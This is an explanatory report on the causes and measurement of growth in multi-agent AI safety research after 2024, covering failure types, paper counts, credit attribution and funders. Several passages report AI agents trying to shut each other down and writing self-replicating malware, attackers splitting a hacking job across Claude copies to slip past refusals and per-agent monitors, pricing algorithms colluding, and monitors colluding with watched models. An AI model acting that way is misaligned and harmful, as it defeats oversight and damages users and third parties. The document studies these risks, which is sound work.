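# What Caused the Growth of Multi-Agent AI Safety Research After 2024

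## What multi-agent safety research is and what attributing its growth means

Multi-agent safety research aims to understand and reduce the risks that arise when AI systems interact. Most AI safety researchers have studied one system at a time, testing whether it follows instructions, deceives its users or helps somebody build a weapon. Published work on interacting systems grew after 2024, and there is more than one plausible explanation. Funders and research organizations were urging outsiders to take up the subject. Companies were starting to sell AI agents in quantity. Researchers in an older academic field had also studied groups of learning programs for years, mostly without calling the work safety.

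### Agents and the people they act for

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings, with limited human direction. A system that searches for flights, compares them, pays for one and puts it in the calendar is an agent, while a chatbot that answers a question about flights barely qualifies.

It is not always clear what counts as an AI agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of 30 agent products, did not choose among the existing definitions but screened for four properties: autonomy, the ability to pursue complex goals, direct interaction with the world, and generality. In practice, a product had to make at least three tool calls on its own and be able to change things on a computer as well as produce text about them.

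An agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for. If a company runs ten agents on its own software, all ten share a principal, and if they interfere with each other, the company can rewrite their instructions or replace them with a single agent. In a multi-principal setting, the agents act for different people or organizations, so no one controls them all. For example, two travelers' agents might compete for the last hotel room. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reflects this distinction by having a separate chapter for agents under "singular governance".

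Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is older than agents built on language models. MARL researchers put several learning programs in a shared environment, often a game. Each program tries actions, receives a score as its reward, and shifts toward whatever scored well. Because the other programs are learning too, each one's environment keeps changing. When a team does well, it can be hard to tell whose action earned the reward. Melting Pot, a test suite that Google DeepMind researchers released in 2021, measures tendencies such as cooperation in these programs. People disagree about whether that makes it safety research.

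### Three ways for a group to fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful classification of multi-agent failures. It sorts them by what the agents are trying to achieve and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that have the same goal. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American rules for making way for an emergency vehicle (pull right) and another on Indian rules (pull left), then put both on the same simulated road. The models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experiment shows that two sensible conventions can conflict badly, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice, because the researchers deliberately chose conflicting rules.

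Conflict here means failure among agents whose goals differ. It includes any outcome that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for the others, so an overfished lake counts as well as a war. GovSim, a 2024 benchmark, tests the lake case by having language models share a stock of fish. Each model gains by catching more today, but the stock collapses if they all do so. Even the best models of the time kept the resource alive in only 54% of runs.

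Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. German gas stations began widely adopting price-setting algorithms in 2017, and economists who studied the change found that margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. The algorithms probably learned to stop undercutting each other. A system that learns from profit can learn to keep prices high without anyone programming it to.

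Better models will probably fix a lot of miscoordination, because agents that share a goal and communicate well can usually agree on a plan. Hammond and colleagues expect better models to help less with conflict and collusion, where more capable agents may do more damage. Fixing one problem can also make another worse. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that training agents to defer to their teammates makes collusion easier, while training them to resist exploitation can make them aggressive.

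### Why agents that are safe alone can cause harm together

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources quotes Tiberio Caetano, chief scientist of Australia's Gradient Institute: "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents." This might be true for several separate reasons.

A group of agents can divide a harmful job into pieces that look harmless. In November 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed a hacking campaign in which the attackers used Claude to break their work into subtasks and handed these to other copies of Claude. An agent that would refuse the whole job may have no reason to refuse its own piece, and a monitor that reads one agent's record at a time may have no reason to flag it.

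Another is that two perfectly aligned agents will still clash if their principals want incompatible things. Safety researchers call an agent aligned when it acts according to its principal's values and preferences. Anderson describes an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) in which several agents worked in one shared codebase, each instructed to convert it to a different programming language. Although this is an ordinary task, the agents tried to shut each other down, and some escalated to self-replicating malware.

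The harm can also be less dramatic. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports a nearly controlled comparison between a single agent serving every user and a team with one agent per user, both given the same requests. In one environment, four to sixteen researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. The single agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, achieved 64% of the best possible result, while a team of agents running the same model and free to message each other achieved 30%. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. Much of the problem seems to have been that no agent took charge of setting priorities. As Sonnet 5 teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

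Groups can work well, so this result is not a general rule. In another of the environments, a fully booked clinic that had to fit in urgent patients, Paliskara and colleagues gave the team a few firm instructions about booking. Its success rate with Opus 5 rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. But a group's safety has to be tested and designed for separately, because testing each member alone does not show that the group is safe.

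### Neighboring work that is not multi-agent safety

Two kinds of research look similar and would inflate any count that included them.

The security of a single agent is a separate topic from multi-agent safety. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the flaw is serious but involves only one agent. If the instructions also make the agent pass them on to other agents, which pass them on in turn, the interaction between agents is part of the danger. Hammond and colleagues similarly exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with one system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors, likewise lists adversarial resilience and multi-agent stability as separate principles for managing agents.

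The other is the use of several agents to do a task better. Programming tools now come with teams of agents that share a to-do list, and many papers examine whether such teams write better code or score higher on benchmarks than a single agent. Those questions are about performance rather than safety, but some studies address both. Paliskara and colleagues cite a 2026 study of simulated firms in which agent teams were more effective than individual agents but less aligned.

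Even with neighboring fields excluded, the boundaries of multi-agent safety are unclear, because a paper on it can also fit under another risk. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, thought multi-agent systems were "more a catalyst of other risks" than a particular risk of their own. On that view, a paper about a swarm of agents attacking a network might reasonably go under cybersecurity. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* put 45 of 2,328 conference papers on safety under the multi-agent heading. It gave each paper exactly one subdomain, so a study of a monitoring system that colludes with the agent it monitors could easily have gone under a different one.

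### Four explanations for the growth

The guidance explanation is that safety researchers followed advice published by funders and research organizations, such as the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, on what to study. The commercial explanation is that companies put agents into wide use, which gave researchers real systems to test and real failures to worry about. The fashion explanation is that agents became the popular subject in machine learning, and researchers moved to it for that reason. The relabeling explanation is that much of the work would have existed anyway, in much the same form, as multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) or something close to it, and is now labeled "safety".

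Guidance, products and fashion may each have caused new work. But some of the work counted as new may be existing research under a new label, and anyone attributing the growth has to subtract that work from the total before dividing the rest among the possible causes.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a survey from before the growth, sorted the safety papers of leading AI companies into categories and found none that fitted best under multi-agent safety. It noted that DeepMind had a team on game theory and multi-agent systems, some of whose work was probably relevant, but that team did not describe itself in terms of safety. The search also missed other relevant DeepMind papers because of details such as a title without the right keywords. If DeepMind's researchers had changed a few words in their titles and abstracts, a later survey could have recorded growth even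 if the research had stayed the same.

Work can also be partly relabeled and partly new, as when a MARL researcher replaces simple game-playing programs with language-model agents and adds a test for collusion.

### Dividing the credit

The counterfactual effect of a cause is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that cause. It sounds simple, and with a single cause it is. With two it gets awkward, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that only guidance and commercial products matter, and that the number of multi-agent safety papers in some period depends on them like this:

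| Guidance | Commercial products | Papers (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 100 |
| Absent | Present | 80 |
| Present | Absent | 30 |
| Absent | Absent | 20 |

From a starting count of 100 papers, removing guidance alone leaves 80, removing products alone leaves 30, and removing both leaves 20. The separate losses of 20 and 70 add up to 90, which is more than the joint loss of 80.

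The surplus comes from papers that need both causes. Twenty papers would exist with neither cause. Guidance alone would add 10 and products alone would add 60, for a total of 70, but the two together add 80. The extra 10 might be studies that used money from a grant call to run experiments on a commercial agent. Removing either cause would eliminate those papers, so adding the two losses counts them twice.

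The Shapley method, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a coalition's gains among its members, deals with this by averaging each cause's contribution over the possible orders in which the causes arrive. Guidance adds 10 papers if it comes first, raising the count from 20 to 30, and 20 if it comes second, raising the count from 80 to 100. Its average is 15. Products add 60 if they come first and 70 if they come second, for an average of 65. The credits now sum to 80, the full growth, because the method splits the 10 shared papers equally between the two causes.

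The share of the growth due to guidance depends on the rule for assigning credit. It is 12.5% if guidance gets credit only for what it achieves alone, about 19% by the Shapley method, and 25% if it gets credit for everything that would vanish without it. These are shares of the 80 additional papers, and dividing by all 100 papers gives different figures. Each calculation is valid, but they serve different purposes. A funder deciding whether its past advice was worth the money should consider the 20 papers that would be missing without it. Someone writing a history that has to assign all the credit exactly once needs something like the Shapley method.

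The choice of rule can matter far more than it does in this example. If the invented numbers were changed so that either cause alone would have produced all 100 papers, removing only the guidance or only the products would lose no papers, but removing both would still lose 80. The Shapley method would credit each cause with 40. The real case might be similar if researchers who followed a funder's advice would have turned to the same subject a few months later because of the products.

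Outside the toy example, the causes may not be separable. Hammond and colleagues justified their recommendations partly by the coming spread of agents, so it may not have been possible to have the guidance without the products. Relabeling also reduces the growth to be divided between the two causes. If 30 of the 80 additional papers would have been written anyway under another name, only 50 can be attributed to guidance and products.

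The largest difficulty is that only one row of the table actually happened, the one in which every cause was present. The other three have to be estimated. No published study appears to have done that for multi-agent safety, so any division of credit among the causes has to be reconstructed from partial evidence, such as the dates of recommendations and papers, the funding statements in papers, and what happened to other subjects that the same funders recommended.

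## How much the research has grown

The number of multi-agent safety papers almost certainly grew after 2024, but no published count shows that the subject grew faster than AI safety as a whole. AI safety was expanding so quickly that a subject could gain many papers just by keeping the same share of the field. Only the growth in multi-agent safety beyond that needs explaining.

### The conference count

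The most useful figures come from the 2026 classification that put 45 conference papers under multi-agent safety. It covered all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and sorted the papers into four classes: AI safety, meaning frontier AI and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model then assigned each safety paper one of 17 subjects and scored, on a seven-point scale, how central safety was to the paper.

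| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Even without NeurIPS, the 2026 conferences accepted more safety papers than all three conferences did in 2025. But safety's share of accepted papers rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, when it nearly tripled, so nothing that first happened in 2025 can have started the growth in safety research.

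Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is the largest subject, with 657 papers. Alignment training has 457. Multi-agent safety ranks ninth of the 17 subjects with 45 papers, behind monitoring (53) and ahead of scheming and deception (34). That is 1.9% of the safety papers and fewer than one in a thousand of all the papers the conferences accepted.

Those 45 papers are a total for eight years, so they don't show whether the number published each year grew. The total would be the same if five or six papers had appeared every year or if most had appeared in 2026. The project's write-up gives no yearly figures for the subject, although anyone could count them from its public data files.

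### Growth that needs no special explanation

Suppose that multi-agent safety had kept exactly the same share of safety papers throughout. The number of multi-agent safety papers in a year is the product of three things:

$$M = A \times s \times m$$

Here *A* is the number of papers the conferences accepted, *s* is the share of those papers that are about safety, and *m* is the share of safety papers that are about multi-agent safety. From 2024 to 2025, *A* rose 1.38-fold and *s* rose 1.46-fold. Together, these increases multiplied the number of safety papers by 2.01, from 370 to 744. The number of multi-agent safety papers would also have doubled even if the topic had become no more popular among safety researchers, leaving *m* unchanged.

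If the 45 papers were spread over the years in proportion to all safety papers, there would be about 4 up to the end of 2023, 7 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 19 in the partial count for 2026. Three quarters would date from 2025 and 2026, so the subject would seem to have barely existed until 2024 and then taken off, even though its share of all safety papers had stayed constant.

The same arithmetic makes some growth close to certain. The number of multi-agent safety papers could have stayed flat from 2024 to 2025 only if the subject's share of safety papers had fallen by half, which seems very unlikely when companies were just starting to sell agents in large numbers.

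An increase that matches the baseline has causes that aren't specific to multi-agent safety. The rise in *A* reflects the expansion of machine learning in general. The rise in *s* might be partly due to funders who paid for safety research of every kind, and they could fairly claim some credit for the multi-agent papers that came with it. But they couldn't claim that their advice to study interacting agents in particular had any effect unless *m* also rose.

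A 2026 dataset on the genealogy of AI safety gives a somewhat lower baseline. It includes a keyword search of arXiv, the public server where researchers post papers, often before peer review. Counting each safety paper once, the search found 890 in 2023, 2,191 in 2024 and 3,813 in 2025. The increase from 2024 to 2025 was 1.74-fold, compared with 2.01-fold at the conferences. Growth in multi-agent papers should therefore be compared with growth in all safety papers from the same source, because a 1.9-fold rise would be above the arXiv baseline but below the conference one.

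In the genealogy dataset, papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, rose from 1,010 in 2024 to 1,777 in 2025. This 1.76-fold increase kept pace with safety research as a whole. Interpretability papers rose from 257 to 657, a 2.56-fold increase. Interpretability added fewer papers but clearly outgrew the field, so of the two, only its growth needs a separate explanation. The dataset's write-up does not give these yearly counts for multi-agent research.

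### What the annual reviews list

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts work from December 2024 to November 2025 into research agendas and estimates how many people pursue each one. It has a new section called "Multi-agent first", much of which is about whose values AI should follow and how AI should fit into human institutions. Two of the section's six agendas are directly about interacting AI systems. One develops theory, mostly game theory, and the other develops tools for testing and auditing groups of agents. The review lists 12 outputs for each and estimates that about 10 full-time researchers work on the theory agenda and 10 to 15 on the tools agenda.

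Twenty to twenty-five full-time researchers is a small community. The 24 outputs are about 3% of the roughly 800 links in the review, close to the 1.9% at the conferences.

These output counts are a poor guide to growth. In the previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, two entries in the section "Understand cooperation" dealt with conflict and game theory among AI systems. The entry for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, listed 2 outputs, and the other listed 4. Going from 6 outputs to 24 looks like a fourfold increase in one year.

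But the whole review grew from about 300 links to about 800, which Arb Research explained by saying, "We looked harder and the field has grown." It also estimates that the field is growing by about 20% a year. If that's right, the field's growth accounts for only a 1.2-fold increase in links, and the remaining 2.2-fold increase has to come from looking harder or including more. As a share of all links, multi-agent work rose from 2% to 3%.

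Even that small rise may be an artifact, because the categories changed. A paper on language models that collude through hidden messages would count as multi-agent safety on most definitions, but the 2024 edition listed it under the detection of deception. That edition also listed Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* under the theory of agency, while the 2025 edition listed Kulveit's *Hierarchical Alignment* in its new multi-agent section. A dataset of questions for testing how AI systems reason about decision theory appears in both editions, so it was not new work in 2025.

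The estimates of the number of researchers don't show whether the research grew either. In 2024, the Center on Long-Term Risk entry listed 10 to 50 full-time researchers and the other entry listed 1 to 10, for a combined range of 11 to 60. The 2025 range of 20 to 25 falls within that, so the number could have doubled or halved.

The new heading is probably the better evidence. Reviewers don't usually create a section for a subject they think is trivial, so the heading suggests that multi-agent work had become more visible to people who follow the field closely. But visibility can rise faster than output, especially in a year when agents were a popular topic.

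### How a wider search manufactures growth

Keyword counts of papers depend heavily on the choice of words, even though they seem more objective than reviewers' categories. The genealogy dataset, which gives yearly arXiv counts for 23 research directions, has this problem. Its early searches used exact phrases, while later ones added synonyms, covered abstracts as well as titles, and used different arXiv categories for different subjects. The search for multi-agent research included robotics. Its author warns that much of the apparent jump in individual subjects comes from the broader searches.

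Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a narrow search for "multi-agent safety" finds 10 papers in 2023 and 15 in 2025, while a wide search with a dozen synonyms finds 60 and 90. The count grows 1.5-fold with either search. But a researcher who used the narrow search for 2023 and then switched to the wide one for 2025 would report a rise from 10 to 90. Most of that ninefold increase would come from the change in search terms.

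Running the same search on every year removes this error, and the series in the genealogy dataset was eventually rebuilt that way. But a consistent search can still be too broad. A paper on how warehouse robots avoid collisions involves several agents and is about safety in the ordinary sense, but it has little to do with the risks in this field. If a search found 20 relevant papers in each of two years, plus 40 robotics papers in the first year and 100 in the second, the count would double from 60 to 120 with no increase in relevant papers. The dataset's interpretability search had a similar problem. Removing the bare word "interpretability" cut the number of papers severalfold, because the word had been matching papers from all over machine learning.

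A narrow search has the opposite weakness, since it can miss old work that went by another name. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents, barely appears in the dataset's arXiv counts before 2024 because the phrase is newer than the research, which had been going on for about a decade. The same could easily be true of "multi-agent safety", and then even a precise search, applied identically to every year, would count wider use of the name as growth in the research.

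Yearly keyword counts of multi-agent safety papers would be of little use unless they came with the exact search terms, used the same terms every year, and were checked by reading some of the papers found. They would also need to be compared with the total for safety research. The series in the genealogy dataset that includes robotics fails at least on precision, and its author advises trusting the shape of such curves more than the numbers.

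### What the conferences leave out

The conference classification misses preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts, where a large part of safety research appears. Its creators acknowledge this and suggest treating it as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning. The omissions are serious for multi-agent safety. The 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, probably the best-known document on the subject, isn't counted because it came out as a technical report. Anthropic's 2026 work on emerging multi-agent systems isn't counted either. The classification also leaves out AAMAS, the long-established conference for researchers who study interacting agents.

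Conference counts can greatly understate how much research is happening, so a low count is weak evidence of little activity. One example is AI control, the attempt to get useful work out of a model safely even if the model is trying to sabotage it. Arb Research names Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute among those working on it, yet the conference classification found only 9 papers on it in eight years.

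Other ways of collecting papers give very different totals. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started from about 350 papers, gathered some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and used Claude to keep those clearly about safety. The resulting database has close to 4,000 papers. It leans toward the topics of the original 350, and its author acknowledges that it covers 2020 and 2021 less well, which would exaggerate growth. ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, uses a much broader definition of safety and finds more papers than that in the United States alone.

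| Count | Coverage | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Conference classification | Three conferences, 2019 to 2026 | 2,328 |
| *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* | Papers found through citations | About 4,000 |
| Genealogy dataset | arXiv keyword search, 2021 to 2025 | 7,672 |
| ETO | English-language articles with a US author, 2019 to 2024 | 11,829 |

ETO puts the American share at 21%, which implies a world total of roughly 56,000 articles, about 24 times the conference figure. The definition also affects the growth rate. By ETO's count, American safety articles increased by 66% from 2019 to 2024, while safety papers at the three conferences went from 9 to 370, a 41-fold increase. The two figures also cover different countries and venues, but the main reason for the gap is probably that ETO's broad definition included a lot of research that was already well established in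 2019. A narrow definition starts with so few papers that even a small increase in number can be a large percentage increase. Multi-agent safety must have started close to zero at these conferences, which accepted only 9 safety papers of any kind in 2019.

Conference counts also lag behind the research. ICLR closed submissions for its 2025 conference in the autumn of 2024, and ICML closed them at the end of January 2025. Much of the doubling "in 2025" therefore reflects research from 2024. Preprints appear sooner, so they are better for dating a change, but they have no common standard for inclusion.

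### How far 45 papers can be trusted

Language models make mistakes when they sort papers, and the subject is small enough for a few mistakes to matter. If the model wrongly gave the multi-agent label to one in 200 of the other safety papers, about 11 of the 45 papers it counted would be mislabeled. Missed papers could be an even bigger problem. The model classified 53,466 papers as outside safety, and if just one in a thousand of those were really about multi-agent safety, it would have missed 53 papers, more than it found. Papers on cooperation between learning programs could easily be missed, since their abstracts might never mention safety.

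There is some evidence of such errors. After the publication of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a reader checked its file of automatic labels against a subject the reader knew well, interpretability at Google DeepMind. About half of the papers were missing, and two papers on other subjects had the interpretability label. The authors replied that the automatic labels were only a first pass, which they had reviewed and corrected by hand. The maker of *The Guardrail*, a website that uses automated scoring to pick out safety papers, also acknowledges that it includes irrelevant papers and omits relevant ones. The makers of the conference classification refined their instructions to the model and published its reasoning for every safety paper, so outsiders can check those classifications. Reading 45 abstracts would take an afternoon, but finding the missing papers among the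 other 53,466 would take much longer.

Classification errors don't necessarily distort measured growth. A classifier that missed half of the relevant papers every year would undercount them but still get the growth rate right. Other safety papers wrongly labeled as multi-agent would tend to double from 2024 to 2025, because safety papers as a whole doubled, and this would pull the measured growth of multi-agent safety toward that baseline. If multi-agent safety really grew faster, the count would understate the difference. Misses could instead overstate growth, because a model that reads only titles and abstracts would catch more papers each year if relabeling became more common.

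Even if every paper were labeled correctly, chance could make the share of multi-agent safety papers appear to grow. At a constant share, 2024 and 2025 together would have about 21 such papers, with 14 of them in 2025. But a split of 4 and 17, or a more lopsided one, would occur by chance about 12% of the time. That would look like a fourfold increase, twice the baseline, but it wouldn't be strong evidence that the share had grown. A split of 3 and 18, a sixfold increase, or a more lopsided one would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

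Pooling all the years gives a fairer test. If multi-agent safety had only kept its share of safety papers, about 34 of the 45 papers should date from 2025 and 2026. The chance of 39 or more would then be about 4%, assuming the papers are independent of each other. A count that high would mean that the subject's share had roughly doubled after 2024, from 1.0% to 2.2%, and would be reasonable evidence of growth beyond the baseline. A count of 34 or 35 would mean that the conference papers show no growth specific to multi-agent safety that needs explaining.

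## The view that funders and research guides caused the growth

AI companies have strong reasons to make their own models behave well, but weaker reasons to study how those models interact with other companies' models. According to the guidance explanation, people outside those companies took up the neglected subject because a small group of funders and researchers persuaded them to. The group spent years arguing that interacting agents could be dangerous, broke the problem into projects that newcomers could take on, and paid for some of those projects.

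### From cooperative AI to multi-agent risk

The campaign began under the name "cooperative AI" in 2020, when Allan Dafoe and seven coauthors published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, an agenda for research on cooperation among AI systems, between AI systems and people, and among people with help from AI. An article in *Nature* followed in May 2021. According to the EA Forum's page *Cooperative AI Foundation*, the Center for Emerging Risk Research committed that same year to funding a new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation.

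By December 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation listed 12 research grants worth about $3.1 million. The earliest, for $500,000, helped Vincent Conitzer set up a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University to study the game theory of cooperation between machines. Another grant paid for the first postdoctoral researcher in Jakob Foerster's group at Oxford. Max Kleiman-Weiner of the University of Washington received $293,574 to study how cooperative norms emerge among AI agents, a project that includes GovSim, the benchmark in which language models share a stock of fish.

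### A forecast that companies would leave the work undone

In September 2024, Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, made the most direct case that multi-agent safety needed outside help. They wanted to identify the kinds of safety research that leading AI companies were likely to neglect, so that other funders would not duplicate the companies' work.

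*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* sorts 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into 11 categories of technical safety research. Each paper is in the single category that fits it best. The researchers drew up the categories first, after reading existing research agendas and consulting experts. A paper qualified if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked at one of the companies. To find papers, the researchers checked the websites by hand and searched arXiv automatically for safety terms in titles.

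Because companies keep some research private, the three researchers also asked what each company stood to gain from each kind of work. They considered reputation, regulation and whether the research would make products more useful, and used this to make tentative predictions.

| Category | Papers | Expected change in companies' effort |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | No large fall |
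| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | No large fall |
| Robustness | 10 | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | No large fall |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Some increase |
| Honest AI | 3 | Some increase |
| Safety by design | 2 | Little change in incentives |
| Unlearning | 2 | Some increase |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Little change in incentives |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Little change in incentives |
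| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Some increase |

Two of the three incentives were weak for multi-agent safety. It is clear whose chatbot is involved when a single chatbot causes harm, but when harm comes from an interaction between several companies' agents, it may not be obvious whom to blame, so each company has less reputational reason to prevent it. Regulators also can't easily write rules for failures that no one is clearly responsible for. The research may also require competitors to test their systems together, which can raise antitrust concerns and expose trade secrets.

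Companies do have a commercial reason to work on multi-agent safety, because agents that cooperate well are more valuable to customers. The three researchers expected this reason to matter more as companies released more agents. But they still thought the unclear responsibility might hold companies back, and they concluded that multi-agent safety might progress slowly without help from governments, civil society, philanthropists or academics.

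This forecast is the closest thing available to an estimate of what would have happened without guidance. It also predates most of the growth, so it is not an explanation invented afterward. If the forecast was right and the research grew anyway, something outside the companies' ordinary incentives must have caused the growth.

But the forecast could be correct even if funders did not cause the growth. It covers three companies, and in its account the subject needs help from outsiders, including academics. University researchers could instead have taken up multi-agent safety because agents were fashionable. The zero is also a little misleading, since the search missed relevant work by DeepMind. The three researchers did not recommend funding multi-agent safety on the strength of their study alone. They said that a funder would also need to know how promising the research was and who was well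 placed to do it.

### A menu of projects

The Cooperative AI Foundation's report of February 2025 turned the general complaint about neglect into a list of things to do. Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, led 44 authors, who listed 30 institutions. Seven gave Google DeepMind as an affiliation, and others came from Anthropic, Meta and many universities. Contributors did not have to endorse every claim, but few AI safety research agendas have had as many contributors or involved as many institutions.

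Besides the three ways a group can fail, Hammond and colleagues describe seven risk factors, which are conditions that make any of those failures more likely. They suggest research on each factor.

| Risk factor | What can go wrong | An example of suggested research |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents with private information deceive each other or fail to reach a deal | Deciding what information to reveal to which agents |
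| Network effects | A small change in one agent or connection alters the whole group's behavior | Monitoring networks of agents |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favors agents with harmful traits | Testing agents against a wide variety of others |
| Destabilizing dynamics | Agents that adapt to each other set off feedback loops | Finding ways to damp the loops |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or can make believable threats | Limiting the power to make commitments |
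| Emergent agency | The group has goals or abilities that none of its members has | Monitoring groups as if they were agents |
| Multi-agent security | Interactions create new openings for attackers | Designing secure protocols for interaction |

The suggestions are deliberately narrow to make it easier for others to contribute. For example, several proposals for keeping advanced AI safe use one AI system to oversee another, and they fail if the two collude. Hammond and colleagues point out that very few people had tested these proposals against collusion. A graduate student with access to two language models could begin such tests within a week.

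More broadly, Hammond and colleagues recommend evaluating agents together as well as separately, developing ways to reduce the risks, and borrowing from fields such as finance that already deal with interacting systems. They also ask governments and other bodies to support the research with funding, prizes and shared infrastructure. Their reason, similar to the one in the 2024 forecast, is that many multi-agent risks are collective action problems, in which everyone would benefit from a solution but no single company gains enough to pay for it.

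The 2025 report grew partly out of the foundation's earlier grants. Six of the 12 grants on the foundation's 2024 list went to people who later co-wrote the report: Conitzer, Foerster, Christian Schroeder de Witt, Akbir Khan, Wolfram Barfuss, David Parkes and Michael Wellman. (Foerster and Schroeder de Witt shared a grant.) This supports the guidance explanation, because it suggests that four years of grants had built a group capable of writing an agenda. But it also makes the number of names on the report weak evidence that the foundation had persuaded anyone new.

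### Governments and bigger funders

The Singapore Consensus gave multi-agent safety research some official backing. Singapore's government convened researchers in April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research, and convened them again in May 2026. The first edition grouped the priorities into assessing risks, developing safe systems, and controlling systems after deployment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends adversarial testing of several agents working together and monitoring of groups of deployed agents, so that defenders can detect coordinated misuse. A new companion report covers managing the risks of agents.

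Multi-agent safety is still not near the top of the list. The 2026 edition calls three kinds of research critical after the past year's events: preventing and withstanding misuse, making openly downloadable models safer, and dealing with AI that resists oversight. Alan Chan and Adam Gleave contributed to both the agenda and the 2025 report, so the agenda was not written independently of people connected to the foundation.

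Much more money came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. Its Scaling Trust program has nearly £50 million for tools and theory that would let AI agents coordinate securely on people's behalf. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven teams building tools and mentions two more working on theory, and the agency adds new teams every quarter. Tariq Elahi's team at the University of Edinburgh, for example, works on the security of the protocols agents use to communicate.

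Only part of the £50 million should count as funding for multi-agent safety. One Scaling Trust team is gathering data from automated manufacturing, and both theory teams work on cryptography and the mathematics of proof. Some of this work may eventually help agents trust each other, but few surveys of safety research would include it.

The clearest instruction to outsiders came in June 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation, ARIA, Google DeepMind and the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences, with support from Google's charitable arm, invited researchers anywhere in the world to apply for a share of up to $10 million. The foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) describes grants of up to $300,000 and up to $1 million for projects lasting one or two years. The full $10 million would pay for 10 of the larger grants or 33 of the smaller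 ones at their maximum size.

Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out four clusters of research:

- **Sandboxes and testbeds.** Researchers need realistic places, such as simulated marketplaces, where many agents can interact for a long time without doing damage. Because the best models are expensive to run in large numbers, one suggestion is to train smaller models to stand in for them.
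- **The science of agent networks.** This covers how the traits of individual agents affect the whole group, and whether a group can change its behavior suddenly as it grows.
- **Agent infrastructure.** Agents need ways to prove who they are, build reputations and make binding commitments. The funders want people to stress-test and strengthen existing systems, because companies have already begun to depend on them.
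- **Oversight and control.** This includes detecting collusion, tracing a failure back to the agents that caused it, and building the equivalent of the circuit breakers that halt trading in a falling stock market.

The funders limited the call to settings where agents have different principals, and excluded safety work on single agents and experiments that use only toy systems. Applications closed in August 2026, and the funders expected to choose the winners that autumn. The Cooperative AI Foundation had announced none on its blog by September 9. So the call may lead to many papers in 2027 and 2028, but its grants can't have caused growth that had already happened.

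Smaller funders have also asked for work on multi-agent safety. In its *Request for Proposals*, Foresight Institute asks for prototypes that reduce the risk of collusion and deception among agents, or help them negotiate and coordinate reliably.

### Guides that left the subject out

Two of the best-known guides of early 2025 gave multi-agent safety little or no place. In January, Anthropic's alignment researchers published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of open problems, to encourage work by others. Its six main categories are evaluating capabilities, evaluating alignment, understanding what models are thinking, AI control, scalable oversight and adversarial robustness. Multi-agent safety has at most a place under "Miscellaneous" at the end, although the discussion of AI control mentions that a monitor might collude with the model it is watching.

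One piece of evidence in the 2024 forecast was that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sat on the Cooperative AI Foundation's board, as did Dafoe, by then at Google DeepMind. The forecast's three researchers took this as a sign that company leaders cared more about multi-agent risks than their publications implied. That evidence should carry less weight, because Amodei's seat on the board did not get the subject onto the main part of Anthropic's list.

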